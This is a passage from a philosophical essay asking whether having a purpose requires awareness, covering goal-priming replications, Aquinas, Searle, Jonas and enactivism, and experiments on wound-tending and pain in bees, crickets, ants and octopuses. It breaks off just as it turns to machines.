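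If this is right, an outcome representation can direct behaviour without the person being aware of it. But the effects are doubtful. In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues repeated the word-search experiment with 98 people and found no benefit from the achievement words. The people who had seen them did slightly worse. Bargh and colleagues had reported that waiting five minutes made the effect stronger, so Harris's team added a delay and tested another 66 people, and again found no effect.

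Reviews that combine many experiments report more favourable results. They express the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the spread of scores within them. Evan Weingarten and colleagues published one such review in 2016, and Wenhao Dai and colleagues published a larger one in 2023. In the early 2020s, Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues collected only close replications, which are attempts to repeat an earlier priming experiment as exactly as possible.

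| Review | Experiments | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Weingarten and colleagues | 133 studies that used words as primes | 0.35 |
| Dai and colleagues | 351 studies that used various primes | 0.37 |
| Mac Giolla and colleagues | 18 replications by teams that included an original author | 0.40 |
| Mac Giolla and colleagues | 52 replications by independent teams | 0.00 |

If *d* is 0.37, a randomly chosen person who has seen the primes will outscore a randomly chosen person who hasn't about 60% of the time. An effect that small is easy to miss. With two equal groups and a true *d* of 0.35, Harris's first experiment had only about a 40% chance of a statistically significant result. But the team found a result in the wrong direction, which had only about a 4% chance of happening under the same assumptions.

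The averages in the two larger reviews could be too high if researchers were more likely to publish successes than failures. Both teams checked for this and found that correcting for it made little difference. However, such corrections can fail if researchers also tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked. The replications by independent teams are less open to this problem, and none of the 52 produced a significant effect in the original direction.

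Those replications covered many kinds of priming, so some goal effects might still be real. Dai and colleagues found that primes naming a behaviour had less influence when people valued the behaviour less, as one would expect if the primes worked through goals. But this pattern comes from the same studies whose reliability is in doubt. Until independent teams reproduce the main effects, this research lends very little support to the claim that people pursue goals without knowing it.

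The checks on awareness are weak as well. Researchers usually ask people at the end whether they noticed any connection between the tasks. Ben Newell and David Shanks, who reviewed research on unconscious influences in 2014, pointed out that such questions can miss awareness people had at the time. Even perfect checks would mostly test whether people were aware of the words' influence. The students knew that they were looking for words or putting fish back, but apparently didn't know why they were doing it so keenly.

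## Arguments that purpose requires awareness

Even if the priming results were reliable, they would show only that people are unaware of some of their goals. They wouldn't show whether a plant or a torpedo, which is probably aware of nothing, can have a purpose. Thomas Aquinas, John Searle and Hans Jonas each argued for a link between purpose and awareness that would help to settle that question. Aquinas's argument concerns the awareness of whoever directs a thing, while Searle's and Jonas's concern the awareness of the thing itself.

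### The archer and the arrow

Aquinas, in *Summa Theologica*, gives five arguments for the existence of God. Without its final step, which identifies the director as God, the Fifth Way runs roughly as follows:

1. Some natural things that lack knowledge act for an end.
2. A thing that lacks knowledge can act for an end only if something with knowledge directs it, as an archer directs an arrow.
3. So something with knowledge directs these natural things to their ends.

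Aquinas supports the first premise by saying that such things nearly always act in the same way and get the best result. Weigel (2024) explains in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way* that by "best" Aquinas means what suits a thing of that kind in its circumstances. Aquinas's examples elsewhere include leaves that protect a plant's fruit and organs that protect an animal from harm.

Aquinas probably has stones in mind too. Weigel cites a passage in which he writes that bodies resist whatever would destroy them and move towards places where they will last, as earth moves downwards. On this view, a caprock that withstands the rain acts for an end, its own preservation, although Aquinas also thought that each thing contributes to the order of the whole.

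The archer is a slightly misleading comparison, because an arrow has no tendency of its own to fly at a target. Owens (2020), in *Aquinas' Fifth Way*, illustrates this with Modestine, the donkey that carried Robert Louis Stevenson's bedding through the south of France. Stevenson imposed the task of carrying the bedding on her, but eating and drinking were ends she had as a donkey. Aquinas thinks God directs things by giving them natural ends like these, not by steering each root towards water.

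It isn't obvious why a natural tendency should need a mind behind it, and Weigel notes that Aquinas states this second premise of the Fifth Way without arguing for it. Owens supports it by distinguishing a goal from an outcome. A volcano may regularly produce a beautifully patterned ash cloud, but the eruption doesn't aim at the pattern. If an archer promises to tell us after the shot what he was aiming at, we can reply that he had no goal, because a goal has to be in place beforehand as a standard that the action can meet or miss. A plant can't think about its future, so Aquinas concludes that if it has a goal, something else with a mind must hold that goal.

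Natural selection challenges this second premise. Roots grow downwards because earlier plants with such roots reached water and left descendants. Owens takes the evolutionary account to imply that a plant aims at nothing and is just an arrangement of materials that gets copied. Someone who agrees with him will reject the first premise. But a Darwinian can instead accept that roots are for reaching water and deny that this requires a mind. According to selected-effects theory, what earlier roots did sets the standard for later ones. A falcon's thin eggshell did not meet a standard that existed before the shell did, although nobody had that standard in mind.

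Selection also answers another of Aquinas's arguments. He points out that heat is useful to living things only up to a certain point, and he thinks physical causes alone can't explain why it so often stops there. But birds that overheated their eggs would have left fewer young, so we should expect most birds alive today to stop warming their eggs in time.

A defender of the Fifth Way can still say that God directs things through evolution. According to George in *What Would Thomas Aquinas Say about Intelligent Design?*, Aquinas accepts that a living thing can result from chance at one level and from an end at another. This view makes the Fifth Way's conclusion compatible with evolution, but it doesn't give anyone who accepts evolution a reason to believe that conclusion.

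A more ambitious defence is that selection can't explain all regular behaviour, because it works only on things that already behave in regular ways. Genes have to copy themselves fairly accurately, for example, and a root's cells have to respond to gravity. Aquinas argued that unless something fixed what a thing tends to do, it would not do one thing rather than another.

This is true, but it moves the argument from leaves and roots to molecules, where the first premise is much less plausible. A molecule's regular behaviour looks more like the ash cloud than like a shot at a target. Aquinas could answer that existence itself is a good, so whatever keeps a thing in existence serves an end. But then almost everything that lasts has an end, and having an end no longer suggests that a thing needs a director.

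Aristotle, from whom Aquinas took many of his examples, thought leaves could be for shading fruit without any mind intending it. *A Plea to Thomists* quotes a remark that some of Aristotle's medieval followers invoked God because they could not make sense of "an unconscious teleology in nature". Selected-effects theory explains such teleology without God, so the second premise needs more support than Aquinas or Owens gives it.

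### Wanting water without wanting H2O

Searle defended his *connection principle* in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) and at greater length in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). According to this principle, an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. The principle applies to aims because an aim is always about what someone is aiming at.

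Searle's starting point is that we think about a thing under some aspects and not others. A man who has never studied chemistry can want water without wanting H2O, although they are the same stuff. Applied to aims, Searle's argument goes like this:

1. To have an aim is to aim at something under a particular aspect.
2. Facts about behaviour and brain activity don't by themselves make it one aspect and not another.
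3. Conscious thoughts do have definite aspects.
4. While a state is unconscious, it consists only of brain activity.
5. So an unconscious state can be an aim only if it is able to cause a conscious thought with the right aspect.

Searle supports the second premise by pointing out that anyone looking for water is also looking for H2O. Asking the man which he wants doesn't help, because we would have to know what he means by "water" and "H2O". Even with a perfect brain scanner, we could only infer his desire from a law connecting patterns of nerve activity with desires. Searle holds that the nerve activity itself has no aspect.

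The connection principle allows unconscious aims and beliefs. A man in a dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, because his brain can produce that thought when he wakes. Searle compares this to calling a substance poison because of what it can do, even while it sits in a bottle.

Searle also considers someone with a bad back who feels nothing while asleep but moves in ways that protect the sore part. We could say either that the pain continued unfelt or that it stopped until the sleeper woke. He thinks this is just a choice of words. On either description, the sleeper's brain is in a state that can cause felt pain and the behaviour that goes with it.

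If a state could never become conscious, however, Searle thinks we should stop describing it as an aim. He proposes replacing such descriptions with a mechanism and a function, as biologists did for plants after Darwin:

| Case | Explanation by an aim or rule | Mechanism | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plant turns its leaves to the sun | It wants to survive | Varying amounts of the hormone auxin move the leaves | Plants that turn their leaves are more likely to survive |
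| A driver's eyes stay on a bumpy road | The driver unconsciously follows a rule to move the eyes against the head's movement | Signals from the inner ear lead the eye muscles to contract | Steady images improve vision |

In the first explanation, a representation of survival causes the plant to turn, whereas in the last, turning causes the plant to survive. Searle calls this change an inversion of the explanation.

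The eye movements are the harder case because they seem intelligent. They adjust to any combination of head movements, correct their own errors, and adapt when the driver puts on magnifying spectacles. Searle argues that the only aim here is the driver's conscious intention to watch the road, and that the eye movements contribute to it without having an aim of their own.

### The reply from function

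In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything except potential consciousness to separate real aboutness from the fake kind. Teleosemantics, which Millikan and others developed, offers an alternative. It holds that a state is about something because of its function, such as indicating a predator or bringing about an escape. Even if an unconscious state now consists only of brain activity, its history could help to fix its content.

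Searle would object that functions aren't objective. He thinks a heart by itself has only effects, and that we call pumping its function because we care about staying alive. If we cared only about the thumping noise, we would have a different idea of heart disease. His view seems wrong for selected effects, because whether earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood is a historical question whose answer doesn't depend on our interests.

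A more serious difficulty is that a state's history may fit several contents equally well. A fan worm lives in a tube on the sea floor and catches food with a crown of tentacles. When a shadow passes over, it pulls the crown into the tube. The state that triggers this movement could be about a shadow, a fish or danger in general. Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with a frog that snaps at flies and other small dark things.

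For the worm, both the shadow and the fish made a difference. It wouldn't have withdrawn without the shadow, and withdrawing helped only because there was a fish. So it doesn't help to say, as with strong and heavy eggshells, that selection favours whichever property made a difference.

Supporters of teleosemantics disagree about what the worm's signal means. Millikan bases its meaning on the system that uses it. Withdrawing protects the worm in the normal way only if there is a predator, so on this view the signal means that there is one. Karen Neander based the meaning on what the worm's sensory system has the function of responding to, probably a sudden drop in light. If a boat's shadow makes the worm withdraw, the signal is mistaken on Millikan's view but correct on Neander's.

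Water and H2O are even harder to tell apart by their history, because every animal that drank one also drank the other. A supporter can reply that the two thoughts are composed differently. Thinking of something as H2O requires concepts of hydrogen and oxygen, which the man in Searle's example may lack and a thirsty dog certainly lacks.

She could also accept that a worm's states are somewhat indefinite. Searle rejects this in his reply to the suggestion that a being without consciousness could still have aims. He imagines a water-seeking zombie and argues that no fact about it could settle whether it seeks water or H2O, and that without such a fact it isn't seeking anything. But this treats definiteness as all or nothing. A goose that retrieves round objects plainly treats them as round and not as her own eggs, even if we can't describe her state more exactly. A partly definite aim seems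 enough for a simple purpose.

The phrase "in principle" creates another problem for Searle, because it makes his principle hard to test on animals. He considers people who have the same brain state as anyone who wants water, but whose brains never let them feel the desire. He says the desire is still accessible in principle because the state could produce conscious desire if nothing blocked it. If a plover never consciously thought of its eggs, we would therefore need to know whether its brain lacked the ability or something was blocking it.

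In *Consciousness and accessibility*, a comment on the 1990 paper, Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether states that can't become conscious count as mental. A biologist who studies the plover's display could take the same attitude. But if purpose requires an aim that is really about something, anyone asking whether the plover has a purpose has to care whether its states are really about something.

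### Experience as the source of content

Some philosophers now defend *phenomenal intentionality*, a more general view than Searle's, according to which the basic kind of aboutness comes from conscious experience. Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave an influential defence of it in 2002, and Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici have since developed their own versions.

An example from Davidson helps show why the view is attractive. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, creates an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on most versions of teleosemantics its states aren't yet about anything. Yet if a branch fell and the copy covered its head, we would naturally say it was trying to protect itself. If the copy has the same experiences as Davidson, phenomenal intentionality explains why.

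However, the copy also has the same nervous system as Davidson and could use what it saw just as flexibly. We might think it has aims for that reason, not because it feels anything. The example therefore counts against explaining aims by history alone, but it doesn't show that having aims depends on experience.

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality also disagree about when unconscious states have content. Searle required such a state to be capable of becoming conscious. Kriegel proposed in 2011 that it has whatever content an ideal interpreter would attribute to it. On his account, a plover might have an unconscious aim because an ideal interpreter would attribute one to it, even if the bird could never become aware of that aim.

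It is also doubtful that experience fixes aims as precisely as Searle's third premise requires. A man with a dry mouth may feel an urge to drink, but the feeling alone doesn't seem to settle whether he wants water or any liquid that would relieve the dryness. His thoughts may settle that, but philosophers disagree about whether thoughts have a distinctive feel of their own. If they don't, experience leaves some of the same indefiniteness that Searle finds in behaviour and nerve activity.

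### Why nothing matters to a torpedo

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas raised a different objection to purpose without awareness in a 1953 essay criticising cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that grew partly out of the work of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. They had called a homing torpedo intrinsically purposeful. Jonas replied that it *serves* a purpose without *having* one.

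In his view, the cyberneticists had noticed that animals sense things and move, and had built machines that do both. They had left out need. An animal senses food and moves towards it because it has to eat to go on existing. Its body constantly breaks down and renews its own material, and when this stops, the animal dies. A machine that someone switches off is still there in the morning. Jonas's argument can be set out like this:

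1. A thing has a purpose of its own only if success or failure matters to it.
2. Success or failure matters only to something that is at least dimly aware of its own needs.
3. A torpedo isn't aware of any needs.
4. So a torpedo has no purpose of its own.

The first premise has some appeal. A torpedo explodes if it hits a ship and sinks if it misses. Neither result is better or worse for the torpedo, but the navy that fired it gains or loses.

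The second premise is much less secure. Jonas thought that all living things have some inwardness, however faint, in which they are concerned with their own existence, so he didn't use the premise to restrict purpose to people, or even to animals with brains. Others have accepted that organisms strive, or that things matter to them, without accepting that all organisms are aware.

The marine biologist E. S. Russell took this position eight years before Jonas's essay. In a chapter of his 1945 book on directed activity in living things, abridged as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), he argues that an organism strives to survive and to reach its normal form, usually without being conscious of it and seldom with foresight. He admits that "striving" sounds psychological, but says biologists have no better word.

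One of Russell's examples is *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped creature with only one cell. When the zoologist Herbert Jennings directed a stream of irritating particles at one in the early twentieth century, it protected itself in several ways:

1. It bent away from the stream.
2. If the particles kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of its cilia, the tiny hairs that draw in water, and so threw the particles off.
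3. If that failed, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute, then came out and contracted again if the particles were still there.
4. After 10 to 15 minutes of this, it broke loose and swam away to build a new tube.

The order sometimes varied. Joseph Dexter, Jeremy Gunawardena and colleagues repeated the experiment with plastic beads in 2019 and also found that individuals differed, but that the milder responses tended to come before contraction and escape.

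*Stentor* stops when it has escaped the irritation and tries something else when it hasn't, and Russell treats both as signs of goal-directed activity. But a machine such as an incubator could also meet both tests. Its heater stops at the right temperature, and an engineer could add a second heater that starts if the first fails. Russell's tests therefore don't show that *Stentor* strives in any sense that an incubator doesn't.

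Enactivists, who explain mind through how living things maintain themselves, offer a better account of the difference. They build on Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's idea of *autopoiesis*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the self-organising, self-maintaining character of living systems. Evan Thompson, an enactivist influenced by Jonas, gives the example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium can live on it, so it has a value that it wouldn't have in a world without life.

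Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-maintenance alone can't explain how things go better or worse for an organism, because a system either maintains itself or doesn't. He added *adaptivity*, an organism's ability to detect that its condition is heading towards a dangerous limit and to act before reaching it. This plausibly excludes a candle flame, which keeps itself going but can't detect that its wax is running out. It would include a bacterium that changes direction as the sugar around it gets scarcer.

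In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson thought it unlikely that a single cell has experiences. He later left open whether all life can feel. His account of why sugar matters to a bacterium is the same whether or not the bacterium can feel.

Someone who sides with Jonas could answer that nothing really matters to the bacterium, just as running out of oil doesn't matter to an engine that needs it. Enactivists can point out that an engine, unlike a bacterium, doesn't make or repair itself, and that someone else decided what counts as its working well. This difference shows that things can be good or bad for the bacterium, but not that the bacterium cares about them, which is what "concern" ordinarily means. The two sides disagree about whether purpose requires caring in that sense, and neither the bacterium's chemistry nor its behaviour settles the question.

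Protection of others is harder for enactivists to explain than self-protection. When a honeybee guarding her hive stings a bear, she usually tears her own body and dies, so self-maintenance can't be what gives her act a purpose. Enactivists could say that the colony maintains itself, but then the purpose would seem to belong to the colony rather than to the bee. The same problem arises for a human guard who risks his life for paintings. Jonas's second premise accounts for the guard more easily, because the guard can care about the paintings whether or not they help keep him alive.

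### Which version each argument would establish

If the Fifth Way succeeded, it would establish the agent-or-designer version of the awareness requirement. A being with awareness but no understanding might be enough, since Owens notes that a chimpanzee can use a stick for a purpose. The argument does not support the behaving-thing version, because its first premise attributes ends to things that know nothing. Aquinas, in *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence*, says that the target is the end of the arrow's motion as well as the archer's.

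Searle's argument would establish a weaker form of the behaving-thing version, in which a thing must be able to become conscious of its end but needn't be conscious of it when it acts. In his example, a man crawls on the floor because a hypnotist told him to, but says he is looking for his watch. Searle accepts that the man unconsciously intends to obey. Phenomenal intentionality would support the full behaving-thing version only if unconscious states couldn't have content, and Kriegel holds that they can.

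Jonas's argument would also establish the behaving-thing version, but the awareness it requires is very undemanding. A creature that dimly felt a need would qualify even if it did not know what it was protecting or that its act averted a threat. If the enactivists are right that things can matter to an organism that feels nothing, the argument establishes no version of the requirement. It would still imply that the torpedo has no purpose of its own, because the torpedo has no needs.

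## Self-protection as evidence of feeling

Jonas thought that nothing can matter to a creature that feels nothing. If he was right, a bee cleaning a burnt antenna has a purpose of its own only if it feels something. The bee can't tell us whether it does, so biologists have to judge from its behaviour. Protection alone is poor evidence, since thale cress defends its leaves and probably feels nothing. But biologists treat some ways of looking after an injury as signs of pain.

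### Detecting damage and feeling pain

*Nociception* is the detection of damage, or of things likely to cause it. It usually begins in nociceptors, nerve cells that respond only to strong stimuli such as intense heat or pressure. *Pain* is the unpleasant experience that often accompanies nociception in people.

A cook who picks up a hot baking tray lets go before it hurts, because a signal has already travelled to her spinal cord and back to her arm. After the pain comes a moment later, she holds her hand under the cold tap and avoids using it for the rest of the evening.

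Pulling away from a harmful stimulus requires only nociception. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which severed octopus arms pulled away from pinches and acid but not from a gentle touch. Hardly anyone would say the octopus felt those pinches.

Looking after the hand is different because the danger has passed, the cook has to aim her care at the right place, and she keeps it up although she has other things to do. *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* gives the usual reason for treating such behaviour as a sign of pain: an injury that feels bad should keep affecting what an animal does. For example, trout injected in the lips with acetic acid rock from side to side and rub their lips, and morphine reduces both behaviours. Elwood (2021), in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, concludes from studies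 like this that pain in fish is unproven but a distinct possibility.

### Whether insects look after their wounds

In *Do insects feel pain?*, Eisemann, Jorgensen and Merritt (1984) argued that insects probably don't feel pain. One of their several reasons was that they knew of no insect that protected an injured part of its body, for example by limping (quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Which Stimuli Are Painful to Invertebrates?*). Ants walked on crushed legs, and male mantises went on mating while the female ate them. Eisemann and his colleagues also thought that insects' brains were too simple and their behaviour too inflexible for pain to be of much use.

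Meghan Barrett and Bob Fischer have since answered these arguments in a paper that Rowe summarises in *Research Summary*. They object that the evidence about mantises and ants was anecdotal. Females eat their mates in only a minority of wild mantis pairings, and in species where this is more common, the males often fight back. People with serious injuries also sometimes carry on as normal in an emergency. Limping may be less useful to an animal with an external skeleton, so its absence is weaker evidence about feeling in an ant than in a dog.

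Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, ran the first experiment to measure whether an insect tends an injured part more than other parts. They used 82 bumblebees from seven colonies:

1. They held each bee still with a sponge. For 30 bees, they touched one antenna for five seconds with a soldering iron heated to 65°C. For 28 others, they used an unheated iron. They held the remaining 24 without touching either antenna.
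2. They filmed each bee for 25 minutes.
3. Four people who didn't know what had happened to each bee timed how long it groomed each antenna.

In the first two minutes, the bees spent this long on average grooming each antenna:

| Soldering iron | Touched antenna | Other antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Heated | 6.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Unheated | 1.19 seconds | 0.55 seconds |

The heat therefore made the bees groom the antenna it had touched, not just groom more in general, but the effect was brief. Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna much more than the other one whether or not the iron had been hot. Gibbons and colleagues also tested nine shorter periods, and only the first two minutes showed a clear effect of heat after they corrected for the number of tests. They had reason to expect an early effect, since crabs and prawns also groom mostly in the first few minutes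 after an injury, but the result needs repeating.

Thomas White, Kate Lynch and colleagues have repeated it in another insect. In *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* (2026), they gave each cricket all three treatments in random order to compare it with itself. In their own account for Down To Earth, *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*, they report testing 40 males and 40 females and filming them for ten minutes each time. After the hot iron, crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the affected antenna as in the control condition and spent about four times as long doing so. The grooming tapered off over several minutes. After the cold iron, they groomed both antennae about equally.

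The effect was less consistent in a related species. Mark Taylor's conference poster *Assessing Antennal Grooming as a Flexible Self-Protective Behaviour in Two-Spotted Crickets* (2025) reports that crickets of both sexes groomed a heated antenna for longer at a time, but that only females groomed it more often.

Eisemann's own example was limping, and injured ants can limp. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) anaesthetised black garden ants and burned the end of one leg. Twenty minutes later, 13 of 30 burned ants were limping, compared with one of 30 that the researchers had only handled. However, the person who scored the limping knew which ants had burns, and an ant might limp simply because a damaged leg no longer works properly.

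Another result from the same study is harder to attribute to a broken part. The researchers cut the end off one leg of each of 100 ants and tested the survivors four days later on a plate that grew steadily hotter. Uninjured ants began to walk faster at 38°C and injured ones at 36°C, even though losing nerve endings should have made the injured ants less sensitive. Being easier to alarm probably makes an injured animal safer, but the change might only be in how strongly its nerve cells respond. In fruit flies, a similar change follows the death of cells that normally quieten the escape circuit, and that explanation doesn't involve feeling.

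### A burnt antenna or a dirty one

Even grooming aimed at the right spot has explanations that don't involve pain, because insects groom for many reasons. *Colony defence in bumblebees (Bombus terrestris)* reports that more bees groomed a few minutes after someone disturbed their nest, although nothing had injured them. In *TRP channel activation and cholinergic signaling in insect thermoregulation*, a drug that blocks certain receptors in the nervous system roughly tripled the time cockroaches spent grooming their antennae.

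The soldering iron experiments rule out general agitation as the explanation, because agitated insects should groom both antennae. But heat might disrupt the signals from an antenna, and the insect might then respond as it would to dust. Cockroaches clean their antennae to improve their sense of smell, and a bee might likewise clean an antenna that had stopped working properly.

Gibbons and colleagues argue that grooming the exact site of an injury probably requires a brain, because frogs and dogs with severed spinal cords move their legs only roughly towards an irritant. But in a study by Fukson and colleagues, such frogs reached the irritant accurately, so good aim doesn't require a brain, let alone experience. Signals from a bee's antenna do go straight to its brain, but much of what brains do, such as controlling breathing, doesn't require experience either.

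It is also unclear whether the grooming is flexible. Schnell and colleagues call a response flexible if an animal can respond to the same injury in different ways depending on the situation, and can change its response if it doesn't work. White and his colleagues tested crickets in more and less stressful surroundings and found that they groomed in much the same way in both. This consistency makes the result more reliable, but it isn't an example of flexibility. An experimenter could test for flexibility by stopping a cricket from reaching its antenna with its legs and seeing whether it rubbed the antenna against something instead.

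### Octopuses and the eight criteria

In experiments published in 2021, the biologist Robyn Crook looked for more than grooming in octopuses. She injected acetic acid into one arm. The octopuses groomed the spot and later avoided the chamber where they had been after the injection. She then numbed the injured arm with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, in a different chamber. Octopuses injected with acid came to prefer that chamber, while those injected with harmless salt water did not.

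This is better evidence than grooming because the octopus responds to the injury by choosing where to go, which no reflex in the arm could do. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) reports a criticism from Schnell and colleagues that Crook did not test a group of octopuses given acid in their arms and then salt water instead of lidocaine. Without that group, we can't be sure that the lidocaine made the difference. The octopuses might have preferred the chamber because the acid was wearing off by the time they were in it.

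*Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) argues against octopus pain on other grounds. Octopuses still swim away from harmful things after surgeons remove a part of the brain that seems to matter for learning by touch, and they still learn from electric shocks which objects to avoid by sight. If pain caused all these responses, it would have to arise separately in several parts of the brain, which the paper argues is unlikely. But an octopus could swim away by reflex and still feel pain when it nurses an injured arm. The surgery shows that no single one of these regions handles every response to injury.

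In the same year as Crook's experiments, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, reported to the British government on whether animals such as octopuses and crabs are *sentient*, meaning able to have feelings. They used eight criteria and stated how confident they were that each group of animals met each one:

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs |
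|---|---|---|
| Has nociceptors | Very high | High |
| Has brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high |
| Has nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | High | Low |
| Responds differently to injury when given painkillers or anaesthetics | High | Very high |
| Weighs the threat of harm against the chance of a reward | Medium | Low |
| Protects itself flexibly when injured or threatened | Very high | Very high |
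| Learns about threats in ways that go beyond simply getting used to them or becoming more sensitive | Very high | High |
| Values painkillers or anaesthetics when injured | High | Very low |

Low confidence means that the evidence is thin, not that the animal probably fails the test. Birch and colleagues call the evidence of sentience "strong" if they have high or very high confidence that an animal meets at least five criteria, and "very strong" if it meets at least seven with that confidence. Crabs meet five and octopuses seven. Birch and colleagues recommended that British animal welfare law cover both groups.

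Tending a wound counts as flexible self-protection. In Schnell and colleagues' fuller wording, the behaviour must be of a kind that probably involves representing *where* on the body the harm is. This criterion tests whether the animal represents the location of the injury, not whether it represents an outcome such as a healed arm.

Another test is whether an animal weighs harm against reward, which is called a *motivational trade-off*. In a 2022 experiment, bumblebees could drink from heated or unheated feeders, which they learned to tell apart by colour. They avoided the heated feeders when both kinds held equally rich sugar water, but used them more as the sugar water in the unheated ones got weaker. Fruit flies will cross a more strongly electrified barrier to reach alcohol than to reach sugar. A withdrawal reflex alone wouldn't vary with the rewards available, so the animal must be comparing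 harm with benefit somewhere in its brain. Schnell and colleagues require the trade-off to be flexible enough to suggest that the animal measures both in a common currency, which might be how good or bad things feel.

Gibbons and colleagues count bees, ants and wasps as having met four of the eight criteria before their experiment. They count grooming as a fifth, which would raise the evidence of pain in these insects to "strong". This new label exaggerates the importance of a few seconds of grooming. The step from four criteria to five is no bigger than the step from three to four, and nobody chose the threshold by measuring how often animals above it feel pain.

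### From behaviour to probability

The inference from tending a wound to feeling pain has four steps:

1. The animal tends its injury persistently and in the right place.
2. When people do this, it is usually because the injury hurts.
3. So the best explanation of the animal's behaviour is that its injury hurts too.
4. So the animal probably feels pain.

The second step has some support beyond what people say about their injuries. Gibbons and colleagues cite an illusion in which people feel burning heat although nothing harmful is touching their skin. Touching the affected part eases the burning, so self-touch can relieve pain itself, not just reduce signals of damage.

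The third step is the weak one. An insect that cleans a wound may be less likely to get an infection, and natural selection would favour cleaning whether or not the wound hurt. LeDoux makes a similar point about fear: he distinguishes the circuits that organise defence from the feeling of fear. Philosophers and biologists have three main replies.

Barrett and Fischer warn against confusing a possible explanation with the best one. Someone who wants to deny insect pain can explain grooming, learning and the effects of drugs separately, but pain might explain all three. This argument would be more persuasive if those who deny insect pain needed separate explanations, but they can also explain all three by saying that selection favours animals that respond well to damage.

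Fischer also suggests why selection might have produced feeling. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* quotes his view that consciousness helps animals set priorities, because stronger feelings signal that more is at stake. He thinks feeling may have evolved early, since any animal that moves about has to balance risks against opportunities. Such an animal needs some way of setting priorities, but it is less clear that this must involve feeling, and the objection denies that it must.

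Birch and colleagues rely on the reply that each criterion an animal meets makes feeling more likely, though no single one is meant to settle the matter. A calculation with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose we initially think there is a 20% chance that crickets feel pain. Suppose also that 90% of species that feel pain tend their wounds, as do 60% of species that don't, because it is useful. Finding that crickets tend their wounds then raises the chance to about 27%. If they also pass three more independent tests that are equally informative, it rises to about 56%.

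If the criteria aren't independent, the effective total is lower. In her foreword to the 2021 report, the psychologist Nicola Clayton wonders whether some of them are linked, such as the two about painkillers. An animal whose injury stops sending signals under an anaesthetic will probably meet both.

The objection about selection also applies to combining markers, which helps only if each marker is at least somewhat more common in animals that feel pain. Suppose tending wounds is so useful that 90% of species do it whether or not they feel pain. Then finding it in crickets leaves the chance that they feel pain at 20%, and if the same is true of every other test, passing all eight leaves it at 20% too. Nobody can directly measure whether a marker is more common in animals that feel pain, because that would require some animals already known to feel pain and others known not to.

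The best available substitute is to find out what people can't do without awareness. Schnell and colleagues apply this to learning. People can sometimes form simple associations without being aware of them, so Schnell and colleagues give more weight to kinds of learning that seem more closely tied to awareness, such as linking a signal to a shock that follows after a gap. Fruit flies can learn across such a gap. An insect's brain might manage it in some other way, but at least the link to awareness doesn't depend on how the behaviour looks to us. There is no comparable evidence for tending wounds, and the frog that wipes away acid without its brain suggests that at least a simple form of wound-tending needs no awareness.

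So wound-tending is probably weaker evidence than some of the other criteria, though its absence would be stronger evidence against pain than its presence is for it. With the original numbers, only 10% of species that feel pain would fail to tend their wounds, compared with 40% of species that don't feel pain, and learning that crickets never tended theirs would lower the chance that they feel pain from 20% to about 6%. Eisemann and colleagues were therefore right that neglecting wounds would be good evidence against pain. The main achievement of the experiments on bees and crickets was to remove that evidence.

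Birch and colleagues want biologists to judge octopuses and crabs by the indicators they already accept for rats. Using the same tests is fair, but we have more reason to expect feeling in rats before any test, because their brains are much like ours and we share a far more recent ancestor with them. The same result can therefore leave us nearly sure about a rat and still doubtful about a cricket. The inference also depends on the assumption that the behaviour was not learned by imitating creatures that feel pain, which is safe for crickets but not for machines trained on human behaviour.

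### What an animal in pain would be aware of

If the cricket's antenna does hurt, the cricket is aware in the sense that it experiences something unpleasant in part of its body. It needn't be aware that it has been burned, that a dirty wound can become infected or that grooming helps to prevent this. Schnell and colleagues likewise say that sentience in general doesn't require an animal to reflect on its feelings.

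Even people who nurse an injury often aren't trying to protect anything. Someone who bangs a toe on a bedpost grabs it because that makes it hurt less. Grabbing it may also protect the toe from a second knock, but that isn't why he does it. Pain's function is to protect the body, but the person who feels it usually just wants it to stop.

Crook's octopuses illustrate the difference. Lidocaine removes the signal that would lead an octopus to look after its injured arm but does not repair the arm, so an octopus that seeks out lidocaine is, if anything, leaving its arm less protected. If Crook's result holds up, the octopus wants relief. We could explain its grooming the same way, by saying that it grooms the sore place because doing so helps.

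A cricket in pain would meet Jonas's awareness requirement, which is only that a creature dimly feel its own needs. Pain alone wouldn't meet a stricter requirement, that a creature acting to protect a thing be aware of the thing and of the fact that the act averts a threat. To show that the cricket met this one, we would need evidence that its grooming depends on what it expects grooming to do for the antenna, and an experiment would have to separate this from the effect of grooming on the pain. Researchers could give an injured animal a choice between a treatment that soothes a wound and one that stings but heals it, which people choose when a doctor explains it to them.

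## Attributing protective goals to machines

Engineers can return many machines to an earlier state and run them again with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a cricket. They can also inspect a machine's program and look up how they trained it. This should make it easier to find out whether a machine protects something on purpose than whether a cricket does. But researchers still disagree about what to look for, and some doubt that a machine's goals can be measured at all.

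### The intentional stance

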